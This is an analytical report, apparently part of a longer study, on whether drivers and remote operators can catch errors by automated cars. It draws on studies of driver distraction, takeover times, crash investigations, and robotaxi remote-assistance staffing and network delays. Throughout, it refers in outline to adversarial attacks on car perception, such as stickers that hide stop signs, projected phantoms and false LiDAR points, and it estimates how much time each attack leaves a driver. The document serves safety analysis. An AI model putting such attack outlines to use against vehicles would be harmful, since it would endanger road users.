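Groups A and B seem to have been careful with Pilot Assist at first and relaxed later, as one would expect of people learning to trust it. But group B's 24.7% comes from only about 36 minutes of driving (last column), and group A's overall increase could be due to chance. Group C drove with Pilot Assist for much longer, nearly 26 hours over the four weeks, and its drivers were busy with other things about a third of the time from the start.

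Training may explain part of the difference. The researchers had stressed the system's limits to groups A and B, but its benefits to group C. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on, so some may have done so because they wanted to eat or use the phone. In that case, the automation did not create the wish, but the driver was still busy while the car drove itself.

Episodes of distraction also lasted longer in group C. In the first two weeks, they averaged 19 seconds with Pilot Assist and 9.9 seconds in manual driving. At the study's average speed of 62 mph, a car travels more than 500 m in 19 seconds. A driver would probably look up several times in that distance, but the study recorded activities, not the length of each glance.

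Taking both hands off the wheel was much rarer. In group A, it rose from 0.5% of the time with Pilot Assist to 6.2%. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reported that drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off after a month with the system as when driving manually. That figure comes from an earlier analysis of group A, so it is not separate evidence.

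In WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, Missy Cummings told the Associated Press that people who take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too. Drivers can also stop paying attention with a hand on the wheel. Group B's drivers kept at least one hand on the wheel practically all the time, yet in the last two weeks they spent a quarter of their Pilot Assist driving time on other tasks.

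IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. According to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024), they covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every 3 miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which mostly prevented the warnings from escalating.

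IIHS reports that many of the drivers quickly learned the timing of the reminders, which has nothing to do with when the road needs checking. A well-timed nudge on the wheel would pass the car's check whether or not the driver had looked at the last sign.

System design may also discourage drivers from stepping in. Some systems switch off whenever the driver steers, while others stay on and share control. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. The researchers asked what owners would do in situations that most people would find worrying. Owners of cars that shared control were 40% to 48% less likely to answer that they would leave the steering to the car. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggested that drivers may avoid steering if they have to keep switching the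 system back on afterward. The survey recorded what owners said they would do, and owners of different brands may differ in other ways.

None of these drivers faced an attack, so applying the results to attacks requires inference. If a car reaches an altered stretch of road at a random moment, a driver like those in group C has about a one in three chance of being busy with something else. Some busy drivers will still be looking ahead, since people can eat with their eyes on the road. The Volvo data comes only from highways, which normally have no stop signs, and drivers may put their phones down when they approach a junction. The figures therefore apply more directly to road patches and false speed limits than to altered stop signs.

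IIHS has not found that the automation makes up for the distraction. Jessica Jermakian, its senior vice president of vehicle research, says in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the institute's data shows no benefit from technology such as adaptive cruise control and lane centring.

### A stopped car in San Antonio

A crash in Texas in February 2024 shows what can happen when a car fails to detect an obstacle while its driver is looking elsewhere. A Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at almost 75 mph at night under BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a highway, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered away.

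The road was straight enough for the Ford driver to see the Honda from 1,300 feet (about 400 m) away, 12 seconds before reaching it. The street lighting was adequate, and another driver had just swerved around the Honda. Drivers find it hard to recognise at night that a car ahead has stopped, particularly in light traffic, when they don't expect it. But the NTSB concluded that the Ford driver had enough opportunity to see the Honda and begin to avoid it.

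The Ford had warned the driver to look at the road 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. At the second warning, the Honda was about 270 m ahead, and hard braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped the Ford in about 93 m. He then looked back and forth between the road and the central screen, which was showing directions to a charging station. His glances at the screen lasted between 1 and 1.6 seconds, and his last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. In the final five seconds, he looked ahead for a total of no more than 0.4 seconds according to one passage of the investigators' report, and about one second according to another.

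The driver had bought the car new and driven it for more than 11,000 miles, so inexperience does not explain his behaviour. He later told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road". The car's monitoring software also classified him as attentive during the last five seconds, because a brief glance ahead was enough to reset its timer.

The crash resembles a hiding attack in its effect, although nobody had tampered with the scene. According to investigators, the car's automatic emergency braking did not activate because the system detected no hazard. They could not examine the failure in detail because the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected had saved nothing from the crash. The car's earlier alerts concerned the driver's eyes rather than the Honda, and it gave no collision warning in the last five seconds before the crash.

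NTSB attributed the driver's behaviour to distraction and to overreliance on the automation, which it also called complacency. The distraction is well documented, but the automation's role is harder to prove, because people also look at navigation screens when driving manually and a single crash provides no comparison between the two conditions. Still, looking ahead for at most one second in five at that speed, after two warnings, is hard to defend as efficient monitoring, even by Moray and Inagaki's standard.

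A second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia a week later, killed two people in similar circumstances. The Ford hit a stationary car at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, again without braking. NTSB again found overreliance on the automation, but the driver was also impaired, speeding and probably using her phone, so this crash is weaker evidence of how automation affects an ordinary driver's attention.

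## Whether drivers can take back control in time

Neither driver in the BlueCruise crashes braked. A driver who is watching the road when the car makes a mistake has a better chance of preventing harm, but still has to respond in time. People's response times vary enormously, and so does the time an attack leaves them to respond.

### From noticing to acting

To take over, a driver has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose a response, and then get hands or feet to the controls and act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long this takes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and counted takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2° or moving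 the brake pedal by more than 10%. After that input, the car still has to slow down or return to its lane before the danger is over.

The 2019 meta-analysis collected 520 average takeover times from its studies, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Urgency explains part of this spread. In one experiment, people braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car counted down from 60 seconds and people took 19.8 seconds, presumably because they had no reason to hurry. People also took longer when they were holding a device or doing a task that needed their eyes. They were quicker if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, but drivers on the road don't get that practice.

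Most of the variation in takeover time seems to come from the mental steps. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which the time to get hands and feet ready hardly changed between situations. In one experiment they list, young drivers took 2.58 seconds to respond on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, while a phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds.

Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warned that their meta-analysis averaged group means, so some individuals could have taken much longer than average. They described collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times. A system that allows only the average takeover time will therefore give too little time to the drivers most likely to crash.

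Almost all of these studies used simulators, and people in real cars seem to respond faster. *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (2021) contrasts typical takeover times of 2 to 3.5 seconds with times below one second in real driving. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The people in those cars were probably trained test drivers who expected to intervene, so the short average may be due more to their training and readiness than to being on real roads.

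### Takeovers without an alert

An alert draws the driver's attention to a problem and often helps them understand it. Level 3 systems depend on such alerts. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) found no universally accepted threshold for how much time drivers need to take over safely. It reports that earlier studies suggested about 7 seconds may be enough, while UN Regulation 157 requires at least 10. The studies that Liang and colleagues compared recommended between 5 and 15 seconds, on average about 6 seconds more than drivers needed to make their first input. The extra time lets drivers steady the car and complete the manoeuvre.

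Drivers are not guaranteed any of this time after a silent failure. The 2019 meta-analysis found that people took over later when they received no request than when they heard or felt one. Even in the experiments without a request, researchers needed a visible event, such as a stationary car ahead, from which to measure the delay. When a car misses a stop sign, no such event occurs and the car simply fails to slow down.

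Surprise adds further delay, though researchers do not always measure it. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) reports a measured average of 2.63 seconds for takeovers that people anticipated and a calculated average of 3.55 seconds, 35% higher, for unexpected ones.

A silent failure can also keep the driver's eyes off the road. In a simulator experiment by Ban and Jeon (*Investigating drivers’ responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks*), a Level 3 system stopped giving feedback without asking the driver to take over. At first, drivers stared at the instrument cluster, where the failure was visible, and were slow to look back at the road. They improved with repeated failures, which is another reason to doubt that practised participants represent drivers facing their first attack.

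### Where the 2.5 seconds comes from

Sato and colleagues assumed a 2.5-second reaction time when they tested their dirty road patch, based on California's handbook for commercial drivers. The handbook gives an average of 1.75 seconds to see and recognise a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to respond physically, or 2.5 to 2.75 seconds in total. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds. The team chose the shortest of these official figures to avoid overstating the attack's success.

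The handbook calls its figures averages, but official guidance has good reason to assume a fairly slow driver. American road engineers also use 2.5 seconds to calculate how far ahead a driver must be able to see to stop. They intend it as a cautious value, since roads have to suit slow drivers as well as quick ones. Sato's team cited the engineers' manual only for lane widths, so their figure does not come from there. Still, 2.5 seconds makes more sense as a safety allowance than as the typical response of someone who is watching the road.

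The handbook's figure is also for braking rather than steering. Sato and colleagues argued that a driver whose car steers itself is as passive about steering as an ordinary driver is about braking, so the times should be similar. They expected real drivers to be slower still, and cited a simulator study in which 40% of drivers did not avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot failed.

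Attentive drivers on a real road were much faster. In a study for BMW, *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested how drivers responded to sudden steering errors on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. Participants drove hands-free at a recommended 65 to 70 mph. A safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift towards the right shoulder, once with an urgent warning and later without one. The 18 drivers for whom the team had video responded 0.417 to 1.435 seconds after the car began to drift.

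Drivers were slower without the warning, even though the silent drift always came second, after they had already experienced one. This order may have made the warning look less useful than it was.

All these times are well below 2.5 seconds, and the fastest are below the 0.903 seconds that the faintest patch needed on average. By the earlier estimate, constant steering errors take a car at 45 mph over a highway lane line in about 0.95 seconds, but move it only about 12 cm in the first half-second. A driver who begins to correct the steering within that half-second could probably keep the car in its lane, but after a full second the car would already be over the line.

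Sato and colleagues concluded that even fully attentive drivers react too slowly, on average, to prevent the damage. The BMW results suggest this is too pessimistic about the quickest drivers, although a quick response did not always keep the car in its lane. Several BMW participants crossed the line with one wheel. They were unharmed because the shoulder was wide and empty. A narrow local road leaves much less room, and a truck may be coming the other way.

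### How carmakers rate controllability

The BMW team wanted to know whether drivers could control the steering error. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, rates every hazard by how well drivers can control it, how severe the injuries could be, and how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Worse ratings lead to stricter design requirements for the system.

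| Class | Meaning | People who can avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% |

The percentages include other road users who could prevent the accident, such as a driver in the next lane who moves aside.

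Researchers measure controllability on the road by triggering the error, recording how long the driver takes to respond, and checking whether the car stays out of danger. Witt and colleagues reported that all the drivers controlled both drifts, with no crashes or near crashes. The safety driver never had to act before the participant did, but sometimes helped stabilise the car afterwards, partly because some participants had steered very sharply.

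A perfect score from 18 people does not show that nearly all drivers can cope. If 10% of all drivers would fail, a group of 18 would still have a 15% chance of including none of them. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can cope, a study needs 29 successes with no failures. To show the same for 99% of drivers, it needs about 300.

The team also triggered the drifts only when the driver was attentive, traffic was light and the shoulder was clear. This isolates the steering error and makes the test safe, but leaves out the drivers most likely to fail. If every attentive driver copes, but a third of drivers are busy with something else, as in group C of the Volvo study, and half of those react too late, only 83% of all drivers would cope. The same error would then move to the worst class. The test also leaves out places with no shoulder, which an attacker can choose.

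ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken sensor. Its companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality, which includes cases where a camera works as designed but misreads the road. Hua and colleagues list both among the standards that guide Level 3 design in the United States, which has no federal regulation for such systems.

### The time left after a missed stop sign

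Drivers notice a swerve easily because they can feel it, but a missed stop sign gives them much less warning. A car that approaches the line at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and normally brakes at 3 m/s² begins to slow 67 m before the line (*v*²/2*a* = 400/6). Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes 29 m (400/14). If the car misses the sign, the driver can see no error until the car passes the 67 m point without slowing, and must be braking hard by the 29 m point. The driver therefore has 1.9 seconds to notice the error and brake, which is the time the car takes to cover the 38 m between those points.

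In general, for a speed *v*, normal braking *a*ₙ and hard braking *a*ₕ, the time budget is

*T* = (*v*/2)(1/*a*ₙ − 1/*a*ₕ)

The table shows what happens if the driver brakes at 7 m/s² after various delays, counted from the 67 m point, assuming the brakes reach full force immediately.

| Delay before hard braking | For comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | Within the range of the BMW drivers | Stops 18 m before the line |
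| 1.4 s | Slowest BMW driver | Stops about 10 m before the line |
| 1.9 s | The time budget | Stops at the line |
| 2.5 s | California handbook | Crosses the line at 46 km/h |
| 2.7 s | Mean of the 2019 meta-analysis | Crosses the line at 54 km/h |
| 3.3 s or more | Unexpected takeover in virtual reality | Crosses the line at 72 km/h, before braking |

An alert driver could therefore stop in time, but only by responding to the car's failure to brake about as quickly as the BMW drivers responded to a swerve. That is unlikely, because half a second after the car should have started to brake, it is going only about 5 km/h faster than it should be. The driver also has to decide that the car has missed the sign and is not just about to brake late.

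The time the driver has to react depends on the road conditions and on how hard the car normally brakes. If a wet road limits hard braking to 4 m/s², the driver has 0.8 seconds. If the car normally brakes at a gentle 2 m/s², it starts 100 m before the line and the driver has 3.6 seconds. A driver could also brake before the car normally would, without waiting for an error, but would then be braking manually at every stop sign.

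Researchers recommend allowing 5 to 15 seconds for takeovers, but they normally measure the time until the car reaches the hazard, so the recommendation is not directly comparable with the 1.9 seconds. Measured their way, the driver has 3.3 seconds before the car reaches the line, which is still well short of the recommendation.

### False braking with a car close behind

When a phantom makes the car brake, the driver notices at once but may not understand why. If the road behind is empty, the driver can let the car stop and lose only a little time. If another car is following, its distance and its driver's reactions determine how long the braking can safely last.

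Suppose that the false braking slows the car at *a* for τ seconds, and that the driver behind brakes equally hard but *r* seconds later. The following car then loses the same amount of speed, *a*τ, but *r* seconds late, so the gap shrinks by

*a*τ*r*

If a car travelling at 20 m/s falsely brakes at 6 m/s², and a driver following 20 m behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 9 m for each second of braking. The driver in front therefore has about 2.2 seconds to cancel the braking and prevent a collision, or 1.1 seconds if the gap is 10 m.

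To cancel the braking, the driver must press the accelerator when the car has apparently detected something in its path. If the obstacle is real, this could kill someone. A careful driver would look ahead and in the mirror before deciding, which takes much of the available time. A driver who sees an obviously flat image on the road might decide quickly, but false LiDAR points or a sign flashed on a billboard may leave nothing to see.

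In the missed-stop example, by contrast, the right response is to brake, which is familiar and usually harmless even if the driver is wrong. A driver who only suspects a problem can therefore act, which makes the 1.9 seconds in that example more useful than the 2.2 seconds here.

### Adding a modelled driver

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* tests the effect of driver reaction time in simulation. Zhou, Alemzadeh and colleagues injected false values for the distance to the car ahead, the curvature of the planned path, or both. They switched off the other safety measures so only a modelled driver could prevent an accident. They varied the driver's reaction time from 1 to 3.5 seconds and ran 360 simulations for each value. The table shows the share of accidents the driver prevented.

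| False value | 1.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the car ahead | 53% | 55% | 40% | 42% |
| Curvature of the path | 78% | 58% | 48% | 40% |
| Both | 71% | 68% | 69% | 53% |

Quick reactions helped most against steering errors, as expected given how fast a car swerves. A driver who reacted in one second still failed to prevent nearly a quarter of the accidents caused by steering errors and almost half of those caused by a false distance. The rates do not change steadily with reaction time, so differences of a few percentage points probably mean little.

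With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the driver still prevented between 40% and 69% of accidents. Leaving the lane or misjudging a distance does not always lead to an immediate crash, so a late response can still prevent one. These simulations varied only how quickly the driver reacted, whereas a real driver may be looking elsewhere, or may notice the error and do nothing.

### What people did in simulated attacks

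*Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks* (Aliebrahimi, 2022) tested 20 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. The drivers set the car to 55 mph. They knew they had to monitor the road and take over if necessary, but not that the study was about attacks. Each person completed four drives of about four minutes, in random order, with a different attack in the last minute of each.

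| Attack | Altered the car's perception? | Noticed it | Stopped the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign | Yes, by script | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Bright light flashing on the windscreen | Yes, by script | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Instrument panel switching off and on | No | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Traffic lights changing every two seconds | No; the lights really changed | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

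Aliebrahimi programmed the car to ignore the stop sign and, in the bright-light drive, to hit a road worker after about 30 seconds unless the driver stopped. No network misread anything, so the experiment tested how people respond to a perception failure, not whether the stickers or the light would cause one.

Half the drivers let the car run the stop sign. Noticing the stickers did not seem to help, since 7 of the 15 people who noticed them stopped the car, compared with 3 of the 5 who didn't notice them. The numbers are too small for a firm comparison, but they suggest that noticing something odd about a sign is neither necessary nor sufficient for correcting the car's error. The crossing had no pedestrians, so some drivers may have seen no urgent reason to intervene.

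It is harder to explain why seven people left the car in control when the bright light blocked their own view of the road. Aliebrahimi attributes this to excessive trust in the automation. These drivers had far longer than two seconds to respond, so they failed because they did not choose to act, rather than because they reacted too slowly.

The reported rates at which drivers noticed attacks are probably too high. After each drive, participants chose from a list of possible unusual events, which for the stop sign included a physical change to the sign. Seeing that option could have prompted a memory or a guess. By the later drives, participants had also encountered other attacks, which would have made them more suspicious than usual. However, people may tolerate risks in a simulator that they would not accept in traffic, because nobody can be seriously hurt.

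In *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, Parker, Zhang and colleagues studied how 32 drivers aged 18 to 26 responded to three attacks. The researchers played false sirens, lit up warning signs on the dashboard, and had an experimenter take control and repeatedly move the car from the left lane to the right. None of these attacks altered what the car perceived. As in the BMW test, people responded physically when the car moved sideways. Five to eight of the eight drivers in each group made large steering movements during the lane changes, but none did so in response to the sirens or dashboard signs.

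About ten minutes of training made drivers much more likely to pull over. Drivers who only received warnings looked at them but did not necessarily change their behavior. The warnings appeared about five seconds after each attack began, which would be far too late for a swerve that crosses the lane line in less than a second. The warnings could still prompt a driver to stop before the next error.

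Ban and Jeon tested 45 drivers in a simulated Level 4 car. Their attacks showed false messages on the central screen, such as a wrong destination or a warning to reduce speed, and played a two-second beep. The car drove normally throughout. Participants responded by pressing a pedal, on average after 3.79 seconds if they had nothing else to do, 4.57 seconds if they were typing on a laptop, and 4.62 seconds if they were typing while playing a spoken word game.

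These times don't show how quickly people would react when a car misreads the road. The beep told people when to respond, but they also had to read a message of about 25 words, and pressing the pedal could mean anything from braking to acknowledging the alert. The effect of typing on awareness of the road is more relevant. When the researchers paused the simulation and asked about the traffic, people with no other task scored 84% on average, while those in the two typing groups scored about 30%. A typing passenger could press the pedal within five seconds of the beep but would still know little about the traffic around the car.

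## What remote operators can see and correct

A robotaxi without a safety monitor has nobody in the driver's seat to catch a perception error. Its human supervisor works at a desk, sometimes on another continent, and in most services does not see the road until the car sends a request for help. The supervisor therefore cannot correct a perception error until the car's software detects that its perception may be wrong.

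### Answering, driving and watching

"Teleoperation" covers three different jobs, which give the operator very different chances of noticing an error. The industry often uses the word for any kind of remote work. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), for example, applies it to both monitoring and controlling vehicles.

In remote assistance, a remote operator answers a vehicle's questions or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps control. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates over the network. In continuous remote monitoring, the operator watches the vehicle's surroundings continuously and steps in if something looks wrong. Only this last role resembles that of a safety monitor in the car.

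American companies mainly use remote assistance. Seven companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, said its staff can only give information and advice. Waymo replied that its agents do not passively monitor vehicles and that it does not expect them to identify when a car needs help. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when software assigns them to it. Zoox said its staff monitor the fleet but play no part in a car's decisions until the car requests help.

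Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot then drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to clear a lane on a fast road, but as of February 2026 they had used it only in training.

### From the car's doubt to the operator's answer

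Motional's reply to Markey describes a typical request. A car in a pick-up area encounters an unusual arrangement of traffic controls, detects its own uncertainty, stops and contacts the remote centre. It sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The operator approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car then rechecks its surroundings and carries out the manoeuvre only if it determines that doing so is safe. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

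Waymo's cars sometimes send remote agents requests for more context even when they could confidently proceed. The system assigns each request to an available agent with the right certification, who answers within "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps driving itself while it waits and usually resolves the question before the agent replies. The agent then returns to a general pool, so if a second car has trouble at the same place, its request may go to an agent who knows nothing about the first car's request.

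What remote operators see varies by company. Zoox says its tool shows what the car's system detects, including sounds, and its planned actions. Motional's operators can access the car's exterior cameras and sensors. techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, citing a company blog post at second hand, says Waymo's agents receive live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect.

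### Where an attack breaks the chain

In a silent failure, such as missing a hidden stop sign, the car doesn't detect a problem, so it doesn't request help and no operator sees the sign. The car might contact the remote centre about something else nearby, such as a delivery van blocking the lane, but the operator would then be focusing on the van.

A false obstacle is more likely to lead to a request for help, because the car may ask for it when it cannot proceed. The operator then has to judge whether the obstacle is real, and that judgment may depend on what the display shows. With false LiDAR points, the camera video shows an empty road while the car's rendering of the scene shows an obstacle. An operator who sees only the rendering has no reason to doubt it. Seeing the video as well makes it possible to notice the contradiction, but the operator still has to decide which is right, since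 poor video could also fail to show a real object in the dark.

The table sets out what each view would probably show. These are inferences from how the attacks work, not test results.

| Attack | Camera video | The car's rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers that hide a stop sign | A readable sign with stickers | No stop sign |
| Pedestrian projected on the road | A flat, odd-looking image | A pedestrian |
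| False LiDAR points | An empty road | An obstacle |
| Object removed from the LiDAR data | The real object | A gap or scattered points |
| Infrared pattern on a sign | A sign in strange colours | The wrong sign, or none |
| Laser timed to the camera's rows | A coloured stripe, perhaps across the traffic light | The wrong signal |
| Direction-turning film over the sensors | A scene shifted to one side | Objects in the wrong places |

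Raw video would expose the first four attacks, if someone looked at it. The last three also corrupt the video, which can help or hinder a remote operator compared with a driver in the car. The operator might notice strange colours on a sign that looks normal from the driver's seat, but might also see a false traffic signal where the driver sees the true one.

An operator also has more time than a Level 2 driver if the car has already stopped. The people tested in the simulated attacks described earlier were in the driver's or passenger's position, so their reaction times are weak evidence of how well someone at a desk would judge a suspicious scene. The surveys that used still pictures are a closer comparison, and their respondents were poor at predicting which scenes would cause problems for the car.

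Even a correct answer from the operator may not fix the error. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would reject unsafe advice, and Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". This check can catch an operator's mistakes when the car's perception is sound, but it relies on that perception, which the attack has altered. If an operator sees that the road is clear and tells a Motional car to proceed, the car will still refuse as long as it detects an object in its path. If the attack has hidden a pedestrian and the operator also misses them, the check won't catch the mistake.

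### The school bus in Austin

Operators also make mistakes when nobody has tampered with the scene. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. The bus was loading children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

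The preliminary account gives no probable cause, and nothing in it suggests an attack. It does rule out bad weather, darkness and the longer network delay to Waymo's overseas staff, because the incident happened in clear weather and daylight and the agent was in Novi, Michigan. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the agent replied, which could have suggested that the signals were off, but NTSB does not say what the agent saw or why they answered as they did.

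The car was right to stop, but the operator's answer led it to break the law. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' replies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the incident casts doubt on the claim that cars ignore dangerous advice. The car may have accepted the answer because its path was physically clear, so a check for collisions would have found no problem. It had requested help because it was uncertain about the bus's signals, which left it little basis for rejecting the answer. An attack that only made a car uncertain could likewise succeed or fail depending on the operator's reply.

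Remote staff are only part of the school-bus problem. In December 2025, before the Austin incident, Waymo notified regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of the company's vehicles in November 2026. Neither number measures how often an operator's answer was at fault.

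### Staffing and workload

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and about 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control*. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though not every vehicle is on the road at once, and Waymo keeps the actual ratio confidential. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour that an agent is on duty.

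At this ratio, agents can answer questions but could not watch every car. An agent who divided each minute equally among 43 cars would give each one 1.4 seconds. Human Progress's *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, a secondary source, reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. With three cars, each would get 20 seconds a minute, still too little to catch most errors that last only a second or two. Complacency would also be a problem for anyone watching cars that rarely fail.

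The seven companies differ in where their remote staff work, how long signals take to reach them and what those staff can make a car do. The delay figures come from the companies' letters and from later correspondence with Markey's office.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way network delay | Most that staff can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas | Suggest a path; move a stopped car at 2 mph |
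| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Drive the car at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | Suggest a path |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Approve a plan or suggest a path |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Give limited guidance |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | Give information and advice |

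About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, although only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex emergencies. In February 2026, Florida was the only state that required remote operators to be in the country, according to a letter from Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars ask for help, so outsiders cannot calculate how busy an operator is. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours and 45 minutes, including 80 minutes of breaks. Waymo judges its agents on the accuracy and speed of their answers, so an agent who stops to investigate a strange mark on a sign may give a better answer but score worse on time.

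### How far the car travels before an answer

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) when it asks for help, and the agent takes 3 seconds to look at the scene and reply. If the signal takes *t* seconds in each direction, and the car brakes at *a* once it receives the answer, it stops after

*v*(2*t* + 3) + *v*²/2*a*

With Waymo's 0.15-second delay to an American centre, the car travels 44 m before the answer arrives. Hard braking at 6 m/s² adds 15 m, for a total of 59 m. The 0.25-second delay to the Philippines raises the total to 62 m. Moving the agent to the United States therefore saves less than 3 m, while answering a second sooner saves 13 m.

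Both distances are far too long for an error such as a missed stop sign, which has to be corrected within a second or two. Waymo says its requests are not meant to help a car avoid collisions in real time. The NTSB describes a collision in Santa Monica, also with no sign of an attack, in which a Waymo car braked from 17 mph but struck a student, who reported minor injuries. The remote agent called 911 after the impact and later directed the car to the kerb.

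Network delay matters more in remote driving than in remote assistance because it affects all steering and braking. Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 4 m at 30 mph and 1.3 m at 10 mph. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for remote assistance.

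Tesla's speed limit gives remote operators much more margin for error. If the operator takes 1 second to react and the network adds 0.3 seconds in total, a car at 10 mph travels about 6 m before it begins to brake and less than 2 m while braking, or about 8 m in all. At 30 mph, it needs about 32 m to stop.

### When hundreds of cars ask at once

A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the surge in these requests created a backlog.

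In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests began to greatly exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Over those 11 hours, the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though Waymo says some were due to ordinary traffic or congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

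Slower answers can quickly create a queue. In a hypothetical example, each agent serves ten cars, and each car drives for two minutes between requests. If an answer takes 10 seconds, the agent can serve all ten cars in 100 seconds, with time to spare. If it takes 20 seconds, serving them all takes 200 seconds, and each car is stopped for about 80 of those seconds, roughly eight times as long as with 10-second answers.

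The waiting cars also affected other people, according to the city. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised for the disruption at a later city hearing and said the surge in assistance requests had also caused the hotline delays.

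The cause was a power cut, not an attack. A single false obstacle would be unlikely to overload a remote centre because it affects only the cars that pass it. But one stationary car can block an ambulance, and several can be harder to clear. Some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. An operator who helps each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

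Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having no power, so its cars ask for confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue of requests in another power cut, but people will check fewer of the cars' decisions at those junctions.

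## Defences in the car and help for the supervisor

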